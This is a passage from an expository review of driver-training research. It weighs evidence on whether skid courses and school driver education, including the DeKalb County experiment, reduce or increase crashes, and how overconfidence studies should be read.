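Christensen and Glad then compared risk on slippery roads with risk on dry roads in both groups. This removes differences that affect all of a driver's crashes, such as a careless style. Suppose that trained drivers had 30% more crashes than untrained ones on slippery roads, but also 20% more on dry roads, where a skid course should matter little. The increase specific to slippery roads would be about 8% (1.30/1.20 = 1.08). Finally, they used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a crash depend on several factors at once, including the course. Both methods also indicated a higher risk on slippery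 roads for trained drivers, but neither result was statistically significant.

All three methods evaluate the same course, and presumably many of the same drivers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be. The significant result also came from the simplest method, which is the most open to selection bias. But the second method is less precise, because it uses four crash counts instead of two. With 100 crashes in each count, a 35% increase would have a confidence interval from a 2% to a 78% increase by the first method, and from a 9% decrease to a doubling by the second. The second method's non-significant result is therefore not evidence that the increase was spurious. Christensen and Glad were uncertain whether the course had raised crash risk, but concluded that it clearly had not lowered it.

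Elvik, Høye and colleagues (2009) covered this kind of training in *Driver Training and Regulation of Professional Drivers*, a chapter of a handbook on road-safety measures. The International Road Federation describes their meta-analysis of six studies of special skills courses, including skid recovery and emergency swerving. Crash rates rose after every type of course, with increases ranging from 12% for car drivers to 45% for ambulance drivers.

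The Federation gives neither confidence intervals nor the designs of the six studies, so its figures may be less certain than they look. If the trained and untrained groups drove the same amount, a 12% increase needs about 1,200 crashes in total to be statistically significant. A 45% increase needs only about 115, but there are few ambulance drivers, and a single study of them might not include even that many crashes. The Federation was also arguing for a policy that neither basic nor advanced training should teach people how to regain control in an emergency.

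The size of the effect also depends on which crashes such a percentage refers to. If a fifth of a driver's crashes happen on slippery roads and a skid course affects only those, a 12% increase in slippery-road crashes would raise the total by about 2%. Slippery-road crashes would have to increase by 60% to raise the total by 12%.

In Sweden, *Training to counteract skid accidents* proposed a research programme after several studies had found no benefit from skid training. According to SWOV, the compulsory courses in Norway, Sweden and Finland either had no effect on crash risk or increased it. This summary is more accurate than the claim that skid courses increase crashes, because only some of these evaluations point to an increase. None of them gives good reason to expect a reduction.

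### Why a skid course might raise crashes

The least controversial explanation for the lack of benefit is that the skill fades. A short course cannot make the right reactions automatic, and most drivers rarely skid, so they get almost no practice afterwards. In a real skid, a frightened driver may react instinctively even after learning that the instinct is wrong.

If drivers only lost the skill they had learned, they would be about as safe as they were before the course. Losing it can raise crashes only if their confidence lasts longer than the skill, as the International Road Federation believes it does. Glad's results do not fit this explanation very well. If drivers lost their skill gradually but kept their confidence, the harm should have grown with time, but it disappeared after a couple of years. The explanation could still hold if drivers forgot the skill within weeks, or if ordinary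 winter driving later corrected their confidence.

Another possibility is that graduates drive more in winter, going out in snow that might keep someone who has never driven on ice at home. In *What is the effect of skid courses?*, SWOV reports that courses focused on preventing skids do not seem to do harm, but that people who have taken one seem less inclined to avoid slippery roads. The reduced fear among the Finnish drivers is consistent with this.

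However, extra driving would have to be considerable to explain the increases. Under the square-root rule from the section on exposure, a 12% rise in slippery-road crashes requires about 25% more driving on such roads. The real figure might be higher, because *Safety Aspects While Operating in Winter* found that slippery roads tend to account for a constant share of crashes regardless of how much of the driving takes place on them. Extra winter trips also have benefits. A person who can now get to work on icy days has gained something from the course, even if their yearly crash risk has risen.

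The remaining explanation is that trained drivers compensate by driving faster or leaving smaller margins. *Measuring car drivers skills economists view* sets out an economic model in which drivers overestimate the danger of slippery roads before the course, and this fear protects them. The course then reduces the risk they perceive by more than it reduces their real risk of skidding. A 1982 study by Bragg and Finn, cited by Twisk, provides some evidence of such fear. In that study, inexperienced young men rated snow-covered roads as more hazardous than experienced drivers did. They also rated high speed as less hazardous, so a course that removed their fear of snow would leave them with little reason to slow down.

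The results for professional drivers help to separate higher speed from extra winter driving as explanations for increases in crashes after a course. Employers and emergency calls largely decide when trucks and ambulances go out, so a course is unlikely to lead their drivers to make many more trips on ice. If the increases among these drivers are real, the likelier causes are higher speed, shorter gaps or less attention. This is only modest support for compensation because those increases are so uncertain.

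The main difficulty for any explanation based on confidence is that the Finnish drivers became more confident and less afraid, but their slippery-road crashes did not increase. Perhaps they gained enough skill to justify the confidence, or perhaps they felt bolder without driving differently. To find out, researchers would need to record how fast and how far graduates drive on slippery roads, and compare them with people randomly assigned to receive no training. The Maryland trial did use random assignment, but too few teenagers took the course to answer the question.

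### From control to experience

Norway kept its track course but changed its purpose. Its roads directorate, Vegdirektoratet, gave the reasons for a new training system in *Ny føreropplæring 2005* (2004). In nearly half of the injury crashes involving car drivers aged 18 and 19, a single vehicle had left the road, which suggested that the drivers had been going too fast for the conditions or for their own skill. Learners therefore needed to judge their own skill accurately and choose a speed to match.

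An examiner cannot easily test that kind of understanding, so the directorate required lessons for the goals it could not measure and assessed learners on the rest. A later consultation paper from the roads administration, Statens vegvesen's *Forslag til endring i forskrift av 1 oktober 2004 nr 1339* (2016), describes the goals of the compulsory parts as things to "experience" and those of the other parts as things to "master".

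Between 2003 and 2006, a road-safety project in Lillehammer tried to improve the track course by adapting it to the learner. A questionnaire sorted young drivers into four types by whether they liked speed and whether they saw the driver or the situation as the main source of danger. In practice, the instructors taught two versions of the course, one meant to reduce the confidence of learners who liked speed and the other to make cautious learners more confident.

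Both versions included braking on different surfaces, adapting speed and road position to the conditions, and staged demonstrations, one of which ended with a car hitting a dummy. In a braking demonstration, instructors typically put learners who liked speed in a car that was bound to fail and cautious learners in one that would succeed. There was more group discussion but less driving time than in the ordinary course.

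Backer-Grøndahl and Ulleberg compared 98 learners who took this course with 71 who took the ordinary one, using questionnaires before the course, just after it and one to two years later. The table compares the first group's crash risk with the second's.

| Crashes | Measure of exposure | Difference in risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Months with a licence | 13% lower | 50% lower to 23% higher |
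| All | Distance driven | 6% lower | 45% lower to 33% higher |
| On slippery roads | Months with a licence | 19% higher | 35% lower to 73% higher |
| On slippery roads | Winter months with a licence | 15% higher | 39% lower to 69% higher |
| On slippery roads | Distance driven | 28% higher | 29% lower to 84% higher |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and the intervals are too wide to rule out either a large benefit or serious harm. Both groups trained on a track, so the study cannot show whether either course was better than no course.

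The questionnaires showed that confidence rose in both groups and among all four types of driver, including those whose confidence the course was meant to reduce. Some of this increase may reflect the driving they did between questionnaires. The four types were also equally confident at the start, which undermines the reason for teaching them differently. In a separate study based on observation and interviews, the speed-lovers felt singled out by their instructors and came to distrust them. One result did favour the adapted course, as its graduates said they more often kept a three-second gap to the car in front, which is especially useful on ice.

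Sweden has moved in the same direction. In 2009 it extended its risk training, putting more emphasis on insight and adding material on alcohol, drugs and tiredness, according to *Förarutbildningssystem i Sverige och internationellt* (Alger, 2018), a review for the Swedish authorities. Compared with new drivers in 2007, those in 2009 preferred safer behaviours in some respects and less safe ones in others. Changes in attitudes are weak evidence about crashes.

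Results from Norway's newer system are more encouraging. According to *Accidents, driving behaviour and safety attitudes among novice drivers*, people who got their licences in 2011–12 had a lower crash risk in their first months of driving alone than those who got them in 2004, before the reform. However, little of this improvement can safely be credited to the track course. Alger notes that learners had also begun to practise more after Norway lowered the minimum age for supervised driving, and that other influences may have contributed.

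Cars have also changed. *Training to counteract skid accidents* already warned that front-wheel drive and anti-lock brakes were changing what skid courses had to teach, and de Winter and Kovácsová consider skid training less relevant now that electronic stability control is common. Glad's drivers and the Finnish learners of 1990 had to correct a slide themselves. Stability control may now act before the driver does, so practising recovery can help less than it could when Norway began its courses.

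## Confidence after training and actual ability

Finnish learners who took the compulsory skid course were more confident on ice than earlier learners. Whether such confidence is dangerous depends partly on calibration, which is how accurately drivers judge their ability and the risk. Calibration stays the same if ability rises as much as confidence, but if only confidence rises, drivers may attempt things they cannot do.

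Suppose a driver on ice can see 70 m ahead and wants to be able to stop within that distance. If the car brakes at 1 m/s², the highest speed that allows this is about 43 km/h, ignoring reaction time. After a skid course, the driver believes that better technique has improved the car's braking by a fifth, and so drives at 47 km/h. If the belief is true, the car still stops in 70 m, and the driver has used the new skill to go faster. If it is false, the car needs 84 m and hits an obstacle 70 m away at about 19 km/h. False confidence can therefore make a driver less safe than before the course, whereas in this example speeding up to match a real gain in skill does not.

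### Three meanings of overconfidence

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, point out that researchers use "overconfidence" for three different errors. Overestimation means thinking one's own performance is better than it is, like a driver who expects to correct eight skids out of ten but manages only five. Overplacement means wrongly thinking one is better than other people. Overprecision means being too certain. For example, a driver might be 90% sure that a car needs 40 to 50 m to stop from 50 km/h on ice, when it needs 96 m. When researchers ask people for ranges that they are 90% sure contain the answer to a factual question, fewer than half of the ranges do.

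These errors do not always occur together. After an easy quiz, people tend to underestimate their own scores but think they did better than others. After a hard one, they overestimate their scores but think they did worse than others. Moore and Healy argue that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so their guesses stay close to what they expected beforehand. If everyone expects to get 5 out of 10 on a quiz and actually gets 9, a typical person might guess 8 for themselves and 7 for others.

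Moore and Healy class driving as an easy task, but correcting a skid is hard and most people rarely do it. Under their theory, drivers could overestimate their ability to correct a skid without thinking they are better at it than others (overplacement). Overestimation also matters more than overplacement when drivers choose a speed on ice, because stopping distance does not depend on how well other people drive. However, the best-known evidence of overconfidence among drivers concerns overplacement.

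### Most drivers rate themselves above the median

Svenson (1981), in *Are We All Less Risky and More Skillful Than Our Fellow Drivers?*, asked 81 people in the United States and 80 in Sweden to rank themselves within their group on either safety or skill. Among the Americans, 88% placed themselves above the median for safety and 93% for skill. Among the Swedes, the figures were 77% and 69%. Since only half of a group can be above its median, many people take this as proof that drivers overrate themselves.

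The finding that most drivers rate themselves above the median is solid. Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2023), in *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*, asked 1,203 American drivers to compare themselves with others in their state. On a scale like Svenson's, 93% placed themselves above the median for safety and 91% for skill. When the scale included an option for exactly average, 15% chose it for skill, and the share above the median fell to 78%.

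One objection is that most drivers can be safer than average if "average" means the mean, because a few drivers have many crashes. Elvik (2013), in *Er det mulig at flertallet av førere er sikrere enn gjennomsnittsføreren?*, estimated long-run crash rates in 11 sets of records and found that between about 60% and 90% of drivers were safer than the mean. In Connecticut, for example, 89% of nearly 30,000 drivers had no crashes from 1931 to 1933. Over the next three years they averaged 0.101 crashes each, compared with 0.114 for all drivers. This is a good objection to surveys that only ask whether people are safer than the average driver, but it does not explain Svenson's result, because Svenson asked people which tenth of the group they belonged to.

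People may also disagree about what good driving is. Someone who corners well and someone who never speeds can each be better than most by their own standard. Svenson's wording made differing standards more likely, because in the question about safety people were told to compare their "skill" with that of others.

The most fundamental objection comes from Benoît and Dubra (2007), in *Overconfidence?*, who show that most people can rationally rate themselves above the median when nobody knows their own ability for certain. They imagine equal numbers of drivers with low, medium and high skill, whose chances of causing a crash in some period are 80%, 40% and zero. At first nobody knows which type they are. After one period, 60% of drivers have not caused a crash. The probability that one of these drivers is highly skilled is

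(1/3) / (1/3 + 1/3 × 3/5 + 1/3 × 1/5) = 5/9.

Such a driver's expected chance of causing a crash is 22%, compared with 40% for the whole population. Given their evidence, all of these drivers are right to rate themselves above average, so 60% of the population will do so without reasoning incorrectly.

No more than 40% of people can rationally place themselves in the top fifth if they do so only when they think they have at least a 50% chance of belonging there. If their beliefs are accurate on average, at least half of those who place themselves in the top fifth must really be in it, and it contains only 20% of people. The table applies this limit to Svenson's Swedish answers on safety and to the American answers that Koppel and colleagues collected on the original scale.

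| Place themselves in | Rational limit | Swedes, safety | Americans, safety | Americans, skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20% | 40% | 22.8% | 46.5% | 34.5% |
| Top 30% | 60% | 51.4% | 70.7% | 60.7% |
| Top 40% | 80% | 65.7% | 86.0% | 76.7% |

The Swedish answers are within the limit. The newer American answers clearly exceed it for safety, but for skill they exceed it only once, by less than a percentage point. Svenson's American answers also exceed it, with 46% of people placing themselves in the top fifth for skill. But only about 40 people answered that question, so the excess is two or three people.

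Even the answers on safety do not prove that people reason badly. If people report the mean of their beliefs about their ability instead of the median, any pattern of answers can be rational. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2015), in *Does the better-than-average effect show that people are overconfident?*, used a test designed to meet this kind of objection and still found that people ranked themselves too highly relative to others, but on easy quizzes rather than driving. Some drivers probably do the same, but Svenson's percentages do not show how many.

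### Comparing self-ratings with tests

A more direct approach is to compare drivers' self-ratings with an independent assessment. In *Self-preserving assessments of skill?*, Groeger and Grande (1996) asked more than 300 drivers to rate their ability compared with a novice's. Those with more driving experience free of crashes and penalties rated themselves higher. A driving instructor then assessed over 100 of them, and their self-ratings were unrelated to their ability as the instructor judged it. These drivers may have been reasoning much as Benoît and Dubra suggest, but crashes are so rare that a clean record is weak evidence of skill.

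*A Survey on Overconfidence, Insurance and Self-Assessment Training Programs* (Sandroni and Squintani, 2004) cites several similar studies in which drivers overrated themselves, including one of 805 British learners. According to the survey, new drivers may do so because they learn to control a car quickly and take this as a sign that they drive well, although they are still poor at detecting hazards. A course that teaches only car control could strengthen this impression.

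Learners' ratings of their own skill do have some predictive value, though. In *Accident liability of novice drivers*, West and Hall (1998) followed 809 British learners and found that these ratings helped predict whether they would pass the driving test. Researchers also compared the self-assessments of test candidates in Finland and the Netherlands with their examiners' assessments, and found that many candidates had judged themselves realistically. Overestimation was more common among those who failed. Some of that difference would appear even if everyone judged themselves equally well, because some people fail through bad luck on the day and then seem to have overrated themselves.

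### Gregersen's experiment

None of these comparisons shows whether training causes overestimation. Gregersen (1996) tested this in *Young drivers' overestimation of their own skill* by randomly dividing 53 learner drivers into two groups at a practice area in Stockholm. Both groups trained for 30 minutes in a car fitted with equipment that reduced its grip.

The instructors tried to make the "skill" group as good as possible at braking and avoiding an obstacle in a critical situation. They tried to make the "insight" group aware that their ability to do this might be limited and unpredictable. A week later, the learners estimated their own skill and took a test of it. The skill group gave higher estimates, but the groups did not differ in actual skill.

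People were assigned to the groups at random, so the different training is the most likely reason for the difference in confidence. The finding that the groups were equally skilled is less certain. With about 26 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.8 standard deviations. With a difference that large, the average member of the better group would outperform nearly four-fifths of the other group. The skill group may have been moderately better at the manoeuvre, which would justify some of its extra confidence.

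The experiment also had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether skill training raised confidence, insight training lowered it, or both. It was too small to show any effect on crashes. Even if 10% of the learners had crashed in the following year, that would have been only about five people.

The experiment is nevertheless an important reason for the interest in insight training, exercises meant to show drivers the limits of their ability rather than extend it. *Driving in Rain, Sleet, or Snow?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes work by Horrey and colleagues, who suggest that insight training could offset the overconfidence that skill training produces. A driver who has tried and failed to swerve on a slippery track has a reason to slow down before the next icy bend.

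But experiencing difficulty does not always reduce confidence. White, Titchener and Cunningham (2011), in *Reducing Optimism Bias in Young Novice Drivers*, randomly assigned 242 young Australian drivers to one of three groups. Before rating their own skill, safety and crash risk, one group did a difficult hazard perception task and another heard that a simulator test would check their ratings. The third group only gave the ratings. Overall, neither intervention changed how people rated themselves, immediately or three months later.

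Among men with several years' experience, those who had done the difficult task were more optimistic about their crash risk than the control group. This comparison involved only 28 men and was one of many, so the difference may be due to chance. The study was also quite different from Gregersen's, because it used a computer task and most of the participants already had a licence. Still, the result suggests that course designers should measure whether their course makes drivers more modest, rather than assume that it does.

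### What instructors meant and what students learned

Skid courses may also have raised confidence because students and instructors understood the courses' purpose differently. In 1996 researchers compared the two groups' views in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. In all four countries, instructors considered anticipating danger more important than manoeuvring the car, while students who had just finished a course considered the two equally important.

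This is probably because the courses relied heavily on manoeuvring exercises, even though their main purpose was to teach anticipation. Students who spend most of a lesson steering out of skids may reasonably conclude that they are there to learn skid control. Each success may also make the next skid seem less dangerous.

The students may have understood their courses correctly. Swedish researchers examined training schedules, observed lessons, interviewed people and sent out questionnaires. They found that skill received the most emphasis at every stage, from the written goals to what students thought the course was about. If the students were right, instructors would need to change the exercises as well as explain their purpose better.

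### From training to confidence to crashes

Overconfidence can explain why a course increases crashes only if the course raises confidence more than ability, the extra confidence makes people drive less cautiously, and the reduced caution causes more crashes than the new skill prevents.

There is fairly good evidence that skid training can raise confidence. Gregersen's experiment showed that the type of training matters, and the Finnish comparison suggests the same. A rise measured only among graduates would prove little, because drivers' confidence grows anyway. *The change of driving self-efficacy during and after driving training* followed 173 learners from their first lessons until a year after their training. Their confidence increased during the training and after they began driving independently, whatever their initial confidence.

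The evidence that extra confidence makes people drive less cautiously is much weaker. Gregersen reasons that drivers who believe they can handle a dangerous situation see it as less dangerous. *Drivers' Assessment of Their Own Driving Ability* fits this idea: in this survey of about 1,300 Swedes who had held a licence for up to two years, those who thought they were more skilful drove less defensively. Young Finns who rated their car control highly in Lajunen and colleagues' survey also reported more violations.

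But these are correlations, and how people drive may affect their confidence. Someone who follows other cars closely for a year without crashing may conclude that they are a skilful driver. A liking for speed could also lead people both to drive fast and to rate their own control highly. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change drivers' confidence at random and then record how they drive.

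A simulator experiment came close to doing this, and its result does not support the theory. It varied the simulated car's grip during four eight-minute practice sessions. People who practised with low grip drove more slowly in later sessions, including one the next day. The result may not apply to real roads, where people can get hurt, but it shows that experiencing low grip does not necessarily make people drive faster.

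By contrast, there is little doubt that less cautious driving leads to more crashes. In the Adelaide study described in the first section, the risk of a serious crash roughly doubled with each 5 km/h above the limit. At that rate, driving 1 km/h faster raises the risk by about 15%. Drivers might not notice such a small change in their speed, so a questionnaire could easily miss it. The effect of confidence on actual driving is thus the least tested part of the explanation and the part that most needs measurements on the road.

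The Finnish researchers replied that greater confidence need not make drivers less safe, because safety depends on how they use their skill. A driver who overestimates the benefit of a skid course but still drives at 43 km/h in the earlier example is no less safe as a result. A driver who judges their own ability accurately can still knowingly take large risks.

Differences in how drivers use their confidence could also explain why skid courses seemed to harm only men in Norway and only the youngest drivers in Finland. If young men are more inclined to use their confidence to go faster, a similar increase in confidence could harm them and leave others unaffected. But neither study measured how drivers used their confidence, so this remains a plausible guess.

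## School driver education and earlier licensing: the DeKalb County experiment

School driver education could increase crashes even if it didn't make pupils overconfident or otherwise change how they drive, because those who take a course may start driving sooner. A teenager who learns at school may get a licence soon after turning 16, while one who depends on a parent's spare time may wait another year.

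The largest test of school driver education was an experiment in DeKalb County, Georgia, from December 1977 to June 1981. By the time it began, critics had undermined the favourable early studies, and both supporters and opponents of driver education had urged the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to settle the question. The agency spent more than $4 million on the project. The final report, *Evaluation of safe performance secondary school driver education curriculum demonstration project* (Stock, Weaver and colleagues, 1983), describes the project's main aim as finding out how much a good course could reduce crashes.

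### What the students learned

The designers identified more than 1,700 things that drivers do and asked safety experts to rate how much each mattered for safety. They built the Safe Performance Curriculum, a course of about 70 hours, from the most important ones. Lonero and Mayhew (2010), in *Review of the Literature on Driver Education Evaluation*, break it down into 32 hours in the classroom, 16 in a simulator, 16 on a practice range, 3 on avoiding collisions and 3.3 on public roads, including 20 minutes at night. Students also practised with their parents.

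Students in the most advanced course of its time thus drove in real traffic for less than 5% of their course hours. At 30 mph, they would cover about 100 miles in those 3.3 hours. In the high-school survey described earlier, new drivers' crash rates fell by more than three-quarters over about 1,000 miles.

A second group took a course of about 20 hours that taught only what students needed to pass the licence test, with one hour on the road. It left out hazard perception, alcohol and drugs, and skid control. Lonero and Mayhew say this course was similar to the standard 36-hour American one, but Williams and colleagues consider it much less substantial. The control group took no school course and learned from parents, friends or commercial driving schools.

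Only students who wanted a licence as soon as possible could take part. The researchers grouped them by sex, school grades and family background, and a computer then randomly assigned 5,464 to the long course, 5,430 to the short one and 5,444 to the control group. The same instructors, recruited from around the country, taught both courses at four centres built for the project, so differences between teachers are unlikely to explain any difference in their results.

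The trained students learned more. On a 56-question knowledge test, the long-course students averaged 48.2 correct answers and the short-course students 44.4. In a 30-minute road test of 459 students who already had licences, the long-course students got 68.8% right, the short-course students 64.8% and the control group 62.1%. The long course, the best available, raised the road-test score only 6.7 percentage points above the control group's.

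Trained students also got licences sooner. Within six months of finishing the course or turning 16, whichever came later, 70.6% of the long-course group had a licence, compared with 66.7% of the short-course group and 58.8% of the control group. The gap later narrowed, and Roberts and Kwan report that 87% of the students assigned to a course got a licence during the study, against 84% of the others. The courses mostly led students to get licences earlier, and added few drivers who would otherwise have gone without one. Williams and colleagues argue that the experiment understates how much school courses hasten licensing, because it admitted only students who already wanted a licence soon.

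### Crashes per student and crashes per licence holder

The long dispute over the results is mainly about what to divide the number of crashes by. Suppose 10,000 students take a course and 10,000 similar students do not, with the following results.

| | Trained | Untrained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who get a licence | 7,000 | 6,000 | 17% more |
| Students who crash | 665 | 600 | 11% more |
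| Share of licence holders who crash | 9.5% | 10.0% | 5% lower |
| Share of all students who crash | 6.65% | 6.0% | 11% higher |

The last two rows describe the same crashes. The crash ratio per student equals the licence ratio times the crash ratio per licence holder, or 1.167 × 0.95 = 1.11. To offset the extra licences, the course would have to lower crashes per licence holder by 14%.

Only the comparison per student keeps the groups that the lottery formed, as an intention-to-treat analysis requires. The course influences which students later get a licence, so the two sets of licence holders may be different kinds of people.

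The invented figures could arise even if the course had no effect on how anyone drives. Suppose 6,000 students in each group would get a licence with or without a course, and 10% of them crash. The course leads another 1,000 to get licences. These students are less keen on driving, and only 6.5% of them crash. The trained group then has 600 + 65 = 665 students who crash, as in the table, and its crash rate per licence holder is 5% lower.

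But the extra 1,000 might be reckless, with 15% of them crashing. The other 6,000 trained drivers would then account for only 515 of the 665 crashes, and the course would have cut their crashes by 14%. The crash rate per licence holder is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it whether the teaching worked.

### The original results and the reanalyses

Several researchers reanalysed the DeKalb data after Stock and colleagues. The table shows what each compared and found.

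| Analysis | Comparison | Crashes among trained students |
|---|---|---|
| Stock and colleagues (1983) | All students assigned to each group | No significant difference |
| Stock and colleagues (1983) | Licence holders in their first six months; trained students had to have finished the course | Long course 16% fewer, short course 17% fewer |
| Lund, Williams and Zador (1986) | All students assigned to the long course or the control group | 11% more |
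| Smith and Blatt (1987) | Students' records over six years | Short course 6% fewer |
| Davis (1990) | The three groups after the first year | No difference |

Supporters of driver education rely on the comparison of licence holders. According to de Winter and Kovácsová, long-course graduates averaged 0.102 crashes in their first six months of licensed driving, compared with 0.122 for the control group. Based on the crash counts implied by the reported averages, the 95% confidence interval is 4% to 27% fewer crashes for the long course and 5% to 28% fewer for the short one, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

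However, selection could explain it. The comparison leaves out everyone who did not finish a course, so it includes only 65% of the students assigned to the long course and 62% of those assigned to the short one, compared with 76% of the control group. The students who finished had somewhat better grades than the control group.

The trained drivers also drove less. In telephone surveys of about 500 licensed students per group, those from the long course had driven an average of 21.1 miles the day before, compared with 24.9 for the control group. Their mileage was lower by about the same proportion as their crashes (16%), so the two groups had almost equal crash rates per mile. Under the square-root rule from the section on exposure, the shorter distance would account for about half of the reduction in crashes, and the other half is small enough to be due to chance. One day's mileage is a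 rough measure, but it gives a reason to doubt that better driving produced the whole reduction.

The two courses did equally well, which is also odd. If teaching made the graduates safer, 70 hours should have helped more than 20, especially since only the long course covered hazard perception. Williams and colleagues say that nobody has explained this satisfactorily. Both courses may have taught the few things that help in the first months, but both comparisons also have the same selection problem. Either way, the result is a reason not to expect too much from lessons about hazards, even though drivers who perceive hazards well crash less.

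In Stock and colleagues' study, the long-course group had 16% fewer crashes per licence holder than the control group, but about the same number of crashes per student. These results are consistent because early licensing was 20% more common in the long-course group. With that many extra licences, crashes per licence holder would have had to be 17% lower for crashes per student to be equal.

Lund, Williams and Zador compared students by the group to which they were randomly assigned, adjusting for small differences in grades, sex, parents' education and occupation, and when students took the course. Students assigned to the long course were 16% more likely to get a licence, 11% more likely to crash and 8% more likely to get a ticket. The increases in crashes and tickets were statistically significant. If about 1,450 students crashed in each group, as Roberts and Kwan's counts suggest, the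 confidence interval for the increase in crashes would be about 3% to 19%. Dividing 1.11 by 1.16 implies about 4% fewer crashes per licence holder, but this figure has the same selection problem as any comparison of licence holders.

Reports of Davis's analysis differ. Williams and colleagues count it among those that found harm, while Lonero and Mayhew report that it found no differences after the first year. Both can be true if earlier licences added crashes only until the control group caught up in getting licences. According to the *National Transportation Safety Board Public Forum on Driver Education and Training* (2005), a report from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, neither Davis nor Lund and colleagues found any reduction in crashes beyond the first six months for the long course or the first 18 months for the short one.

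Peck (1996), in *Effectiveness of Novice Driver Education*, concluded that the training had brought no safety benefit and had increased teenage crashes by promoting earlier licensing. In 2011 Peck wrote more favourably of a small reduction in crashes per licensed driver, which de Winter and Kovácsová say was detectable for up to 18 months. The two conclusions are compatible because the first is about all the teenagers in a county where schools offer a course, while the second is about only those with licences.

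In the six-year records, Smith and Blatt found 6% fewer crashes among students of both sexes who had taken the short course, and fewer traffic convictions among men who had taken either course. Peck pointed out that this would mean the training had a delayed effect. That makes these records the most puzzling, because the benefit of a 20-hour course should be greatest soon after it ends. Davis also found no such difference, so the crash result is weak evidence that the short course worked.

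The experiment's main weakness was its control group. To persuade control students to take part, the researchers offered them the same insurance discounts as the trained students if they passed a special road test. Lonero and Mayhew object that some may have prepared thoroughly for the test, and that nobody recorded how much instruction the control group received. Such preparation could have hidden some of the benefit of training, but it does not explain why Lund and colleagues found more crashes in the long-course group.

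Low participation made the Maryland trial's result very imprecise, but it is a much smaller problem in DeKalb, where well over 60% of students assigned to a course completed it. From Roberts and Kwan's counts, the 95% interval for students who crashed runs from 2% fewer to 9% more. Adjusting for students who did not finish extends the lower end only to about 4% fewer. A course might still have lowered crashes per licence holder by more than that, while the extra licences cancelled the benefit.

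### States and towns

*Driver education and fatal crash involvement of teenaged drivers* (Robertson and Zador, 1978) compared 27 American states. Where more 16- and 17-year-olds took driver education at school, many more of them had licences, but the rate of fatal crashes per licence holder was no lower. States that trained more of their teenagers therefore had, on average, many more fatal crashes per teenager. An earlier version with the same title (Robertson and Zador, 1977) attributed at least 2,000 fatal crashes a year to the extra licences.

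They estimated that about 80% of the 16- and 17-year-olds who took a course would otherwise have waited until at least 18 for a licence, far more than the DeKalb experiment suggests. One likely reason is licensing law. Williams and colleagues note that many states let driver-education graduates have a licence at 16 but make other teenagers wait until 18. If similar rules were common in the 1970s, the 80% partly measures their effect, and a course that didn't allow earlier licensing would have a smaller effect.

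States also differ in ways that could affect both training and crashes. Rural states, for example, might train more teenagers because more of them need to drive, and might have more fatal crashes because of their roads. In 1990 Levy compared 47 states and found that driver education was associated with fewer fatal crashes. Because similar methods have produced opposite results, comparisons between states are poor evidence of how driver education affects safety.

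Changes within communities are more informative. In 1976 Connecticut stopped paying for high-school driver education, and nine school systems dropped their courses. *Crash involvement of teenaged drivers when driver education is eliminated from high school* (Robertson, 1980) compared these communities with others of similar size that kept the course with local money. Where schools dropped the course, far fewer 16- and 17-year-olds got licences and far fewer were in crashes.

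The communities chose whether to keep the course, so it was not assigned at random. Parents in towns that paid to keep it may have been more eager for their children to drive. But a steady difference like that would not explain why licensing fell once the course ended, and the effect was in the same direction as in the DeKalb experiment.

A course can also delay licensing if it makes a licence harder to get. In 1993 Louisiana began to require a 26-hour course, costing several hundred dollars, for anyone who wanted a licence at 15. Those who waited until 16 needed only a six-hour course. About a third fewer 15-year-olds got licences, and crashes per 15-year-old, licensed or not, fell by 11 to 20%. Those figures imply that crashes per licensed 15-year-old rose by roughly 20 to 33%, so anyone who looked only at licence holders would have judged the change a failure. The rate may have risen because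 the teenagers who still paid for an early licence were the ones who drove most.

### The three trials in the Cochrane review

Roberts and Kwan combined the DeKalb data with those from two smaller randomised trials in a review for Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews health evidence. The pooled ratio of students who crashed was 1.03, with a 95% interval from 0.98 to 1.08. DeKalb supplies 92% of the weight, so the review adds little independent evidence on crashes.

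The New Zealand trial provides stronger evidence about licensing. Young men who were offered a course took an average of 111 days to get a licence, compared with 300 days for those who were not. For young women, the figures were 105 and 415 days. These delays are much longer than in DeKalb, where everyone had said they wanted a licence quickly. According to Lonero and Mayhew, the young women offered a course, who got their licences ten months earlier, also had significantly more collisions than their control group.

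In the Australian trial, 42% of the trained drivers and 42% of the untrained drivers had crashed since getting a licence. All of them held learner permits when the trial began, and Roberts and Kwan found no data on whether training helped them get their licences sooner.

Roberts and Kwan concluded that driver education leads to earlier licensing and may modestly increase the share of teenagers who crash. The evidence for earlier licensing is strong, but the increase in crashes is possible, not established. They also considered a British scheme in which driving examiners gave 50-minute talks in schools. They calculated that if the talks raised the number of licensed teenagers by 2%, another 27 teenagers a year might die or be seriously injured. The 2% is an assumption, and a talk may well affect licensing less than a full course does.

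Lonero and Mayhew criticise Roberts and Kwan's review for leaving out a 1979 Californian experiment. Dreyer and Janke randomly assigned about 2,000 students to practise for the same total time, either entirely on public roads or partly on an off-road range. In their first year of driving, the range students had 33% fewer crashes, a statistically significant difference. Roberts and Kwan excluded the experiment because it had no untrained group, which was reasonable given their question.

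The Californian result is still some of the best evidence that the content of a course can matter. Both groups took about the same time to get licences, so earlier licensing cannot explain the difference. But the range students had done worse on a knowledge test and in a simulator, and nobody measured how far they drove afterwards. The long DeKalb course included 16 hours on a range but produced no comparable benefit, so the size of the Californian effect is hard to believe until another study replicates it.

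A broader pool of studies also shows little effect per driver. Lonero and Mayhew describe Elvik and Vaa's 2004 analysis of 16 studies, in which trained drivers had 1.9% fewer crashes than others, with an interval from no difference to 3.8% fewer. The experiments alone showed no difference per driver, give or take 4%, but trained drivers had 11% more crashes per kilometre. Low-mileage bias may partly explain this higher rate, since the trained students in DeKalb drove less than the control group.

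### Whether earlier driving is a benefit

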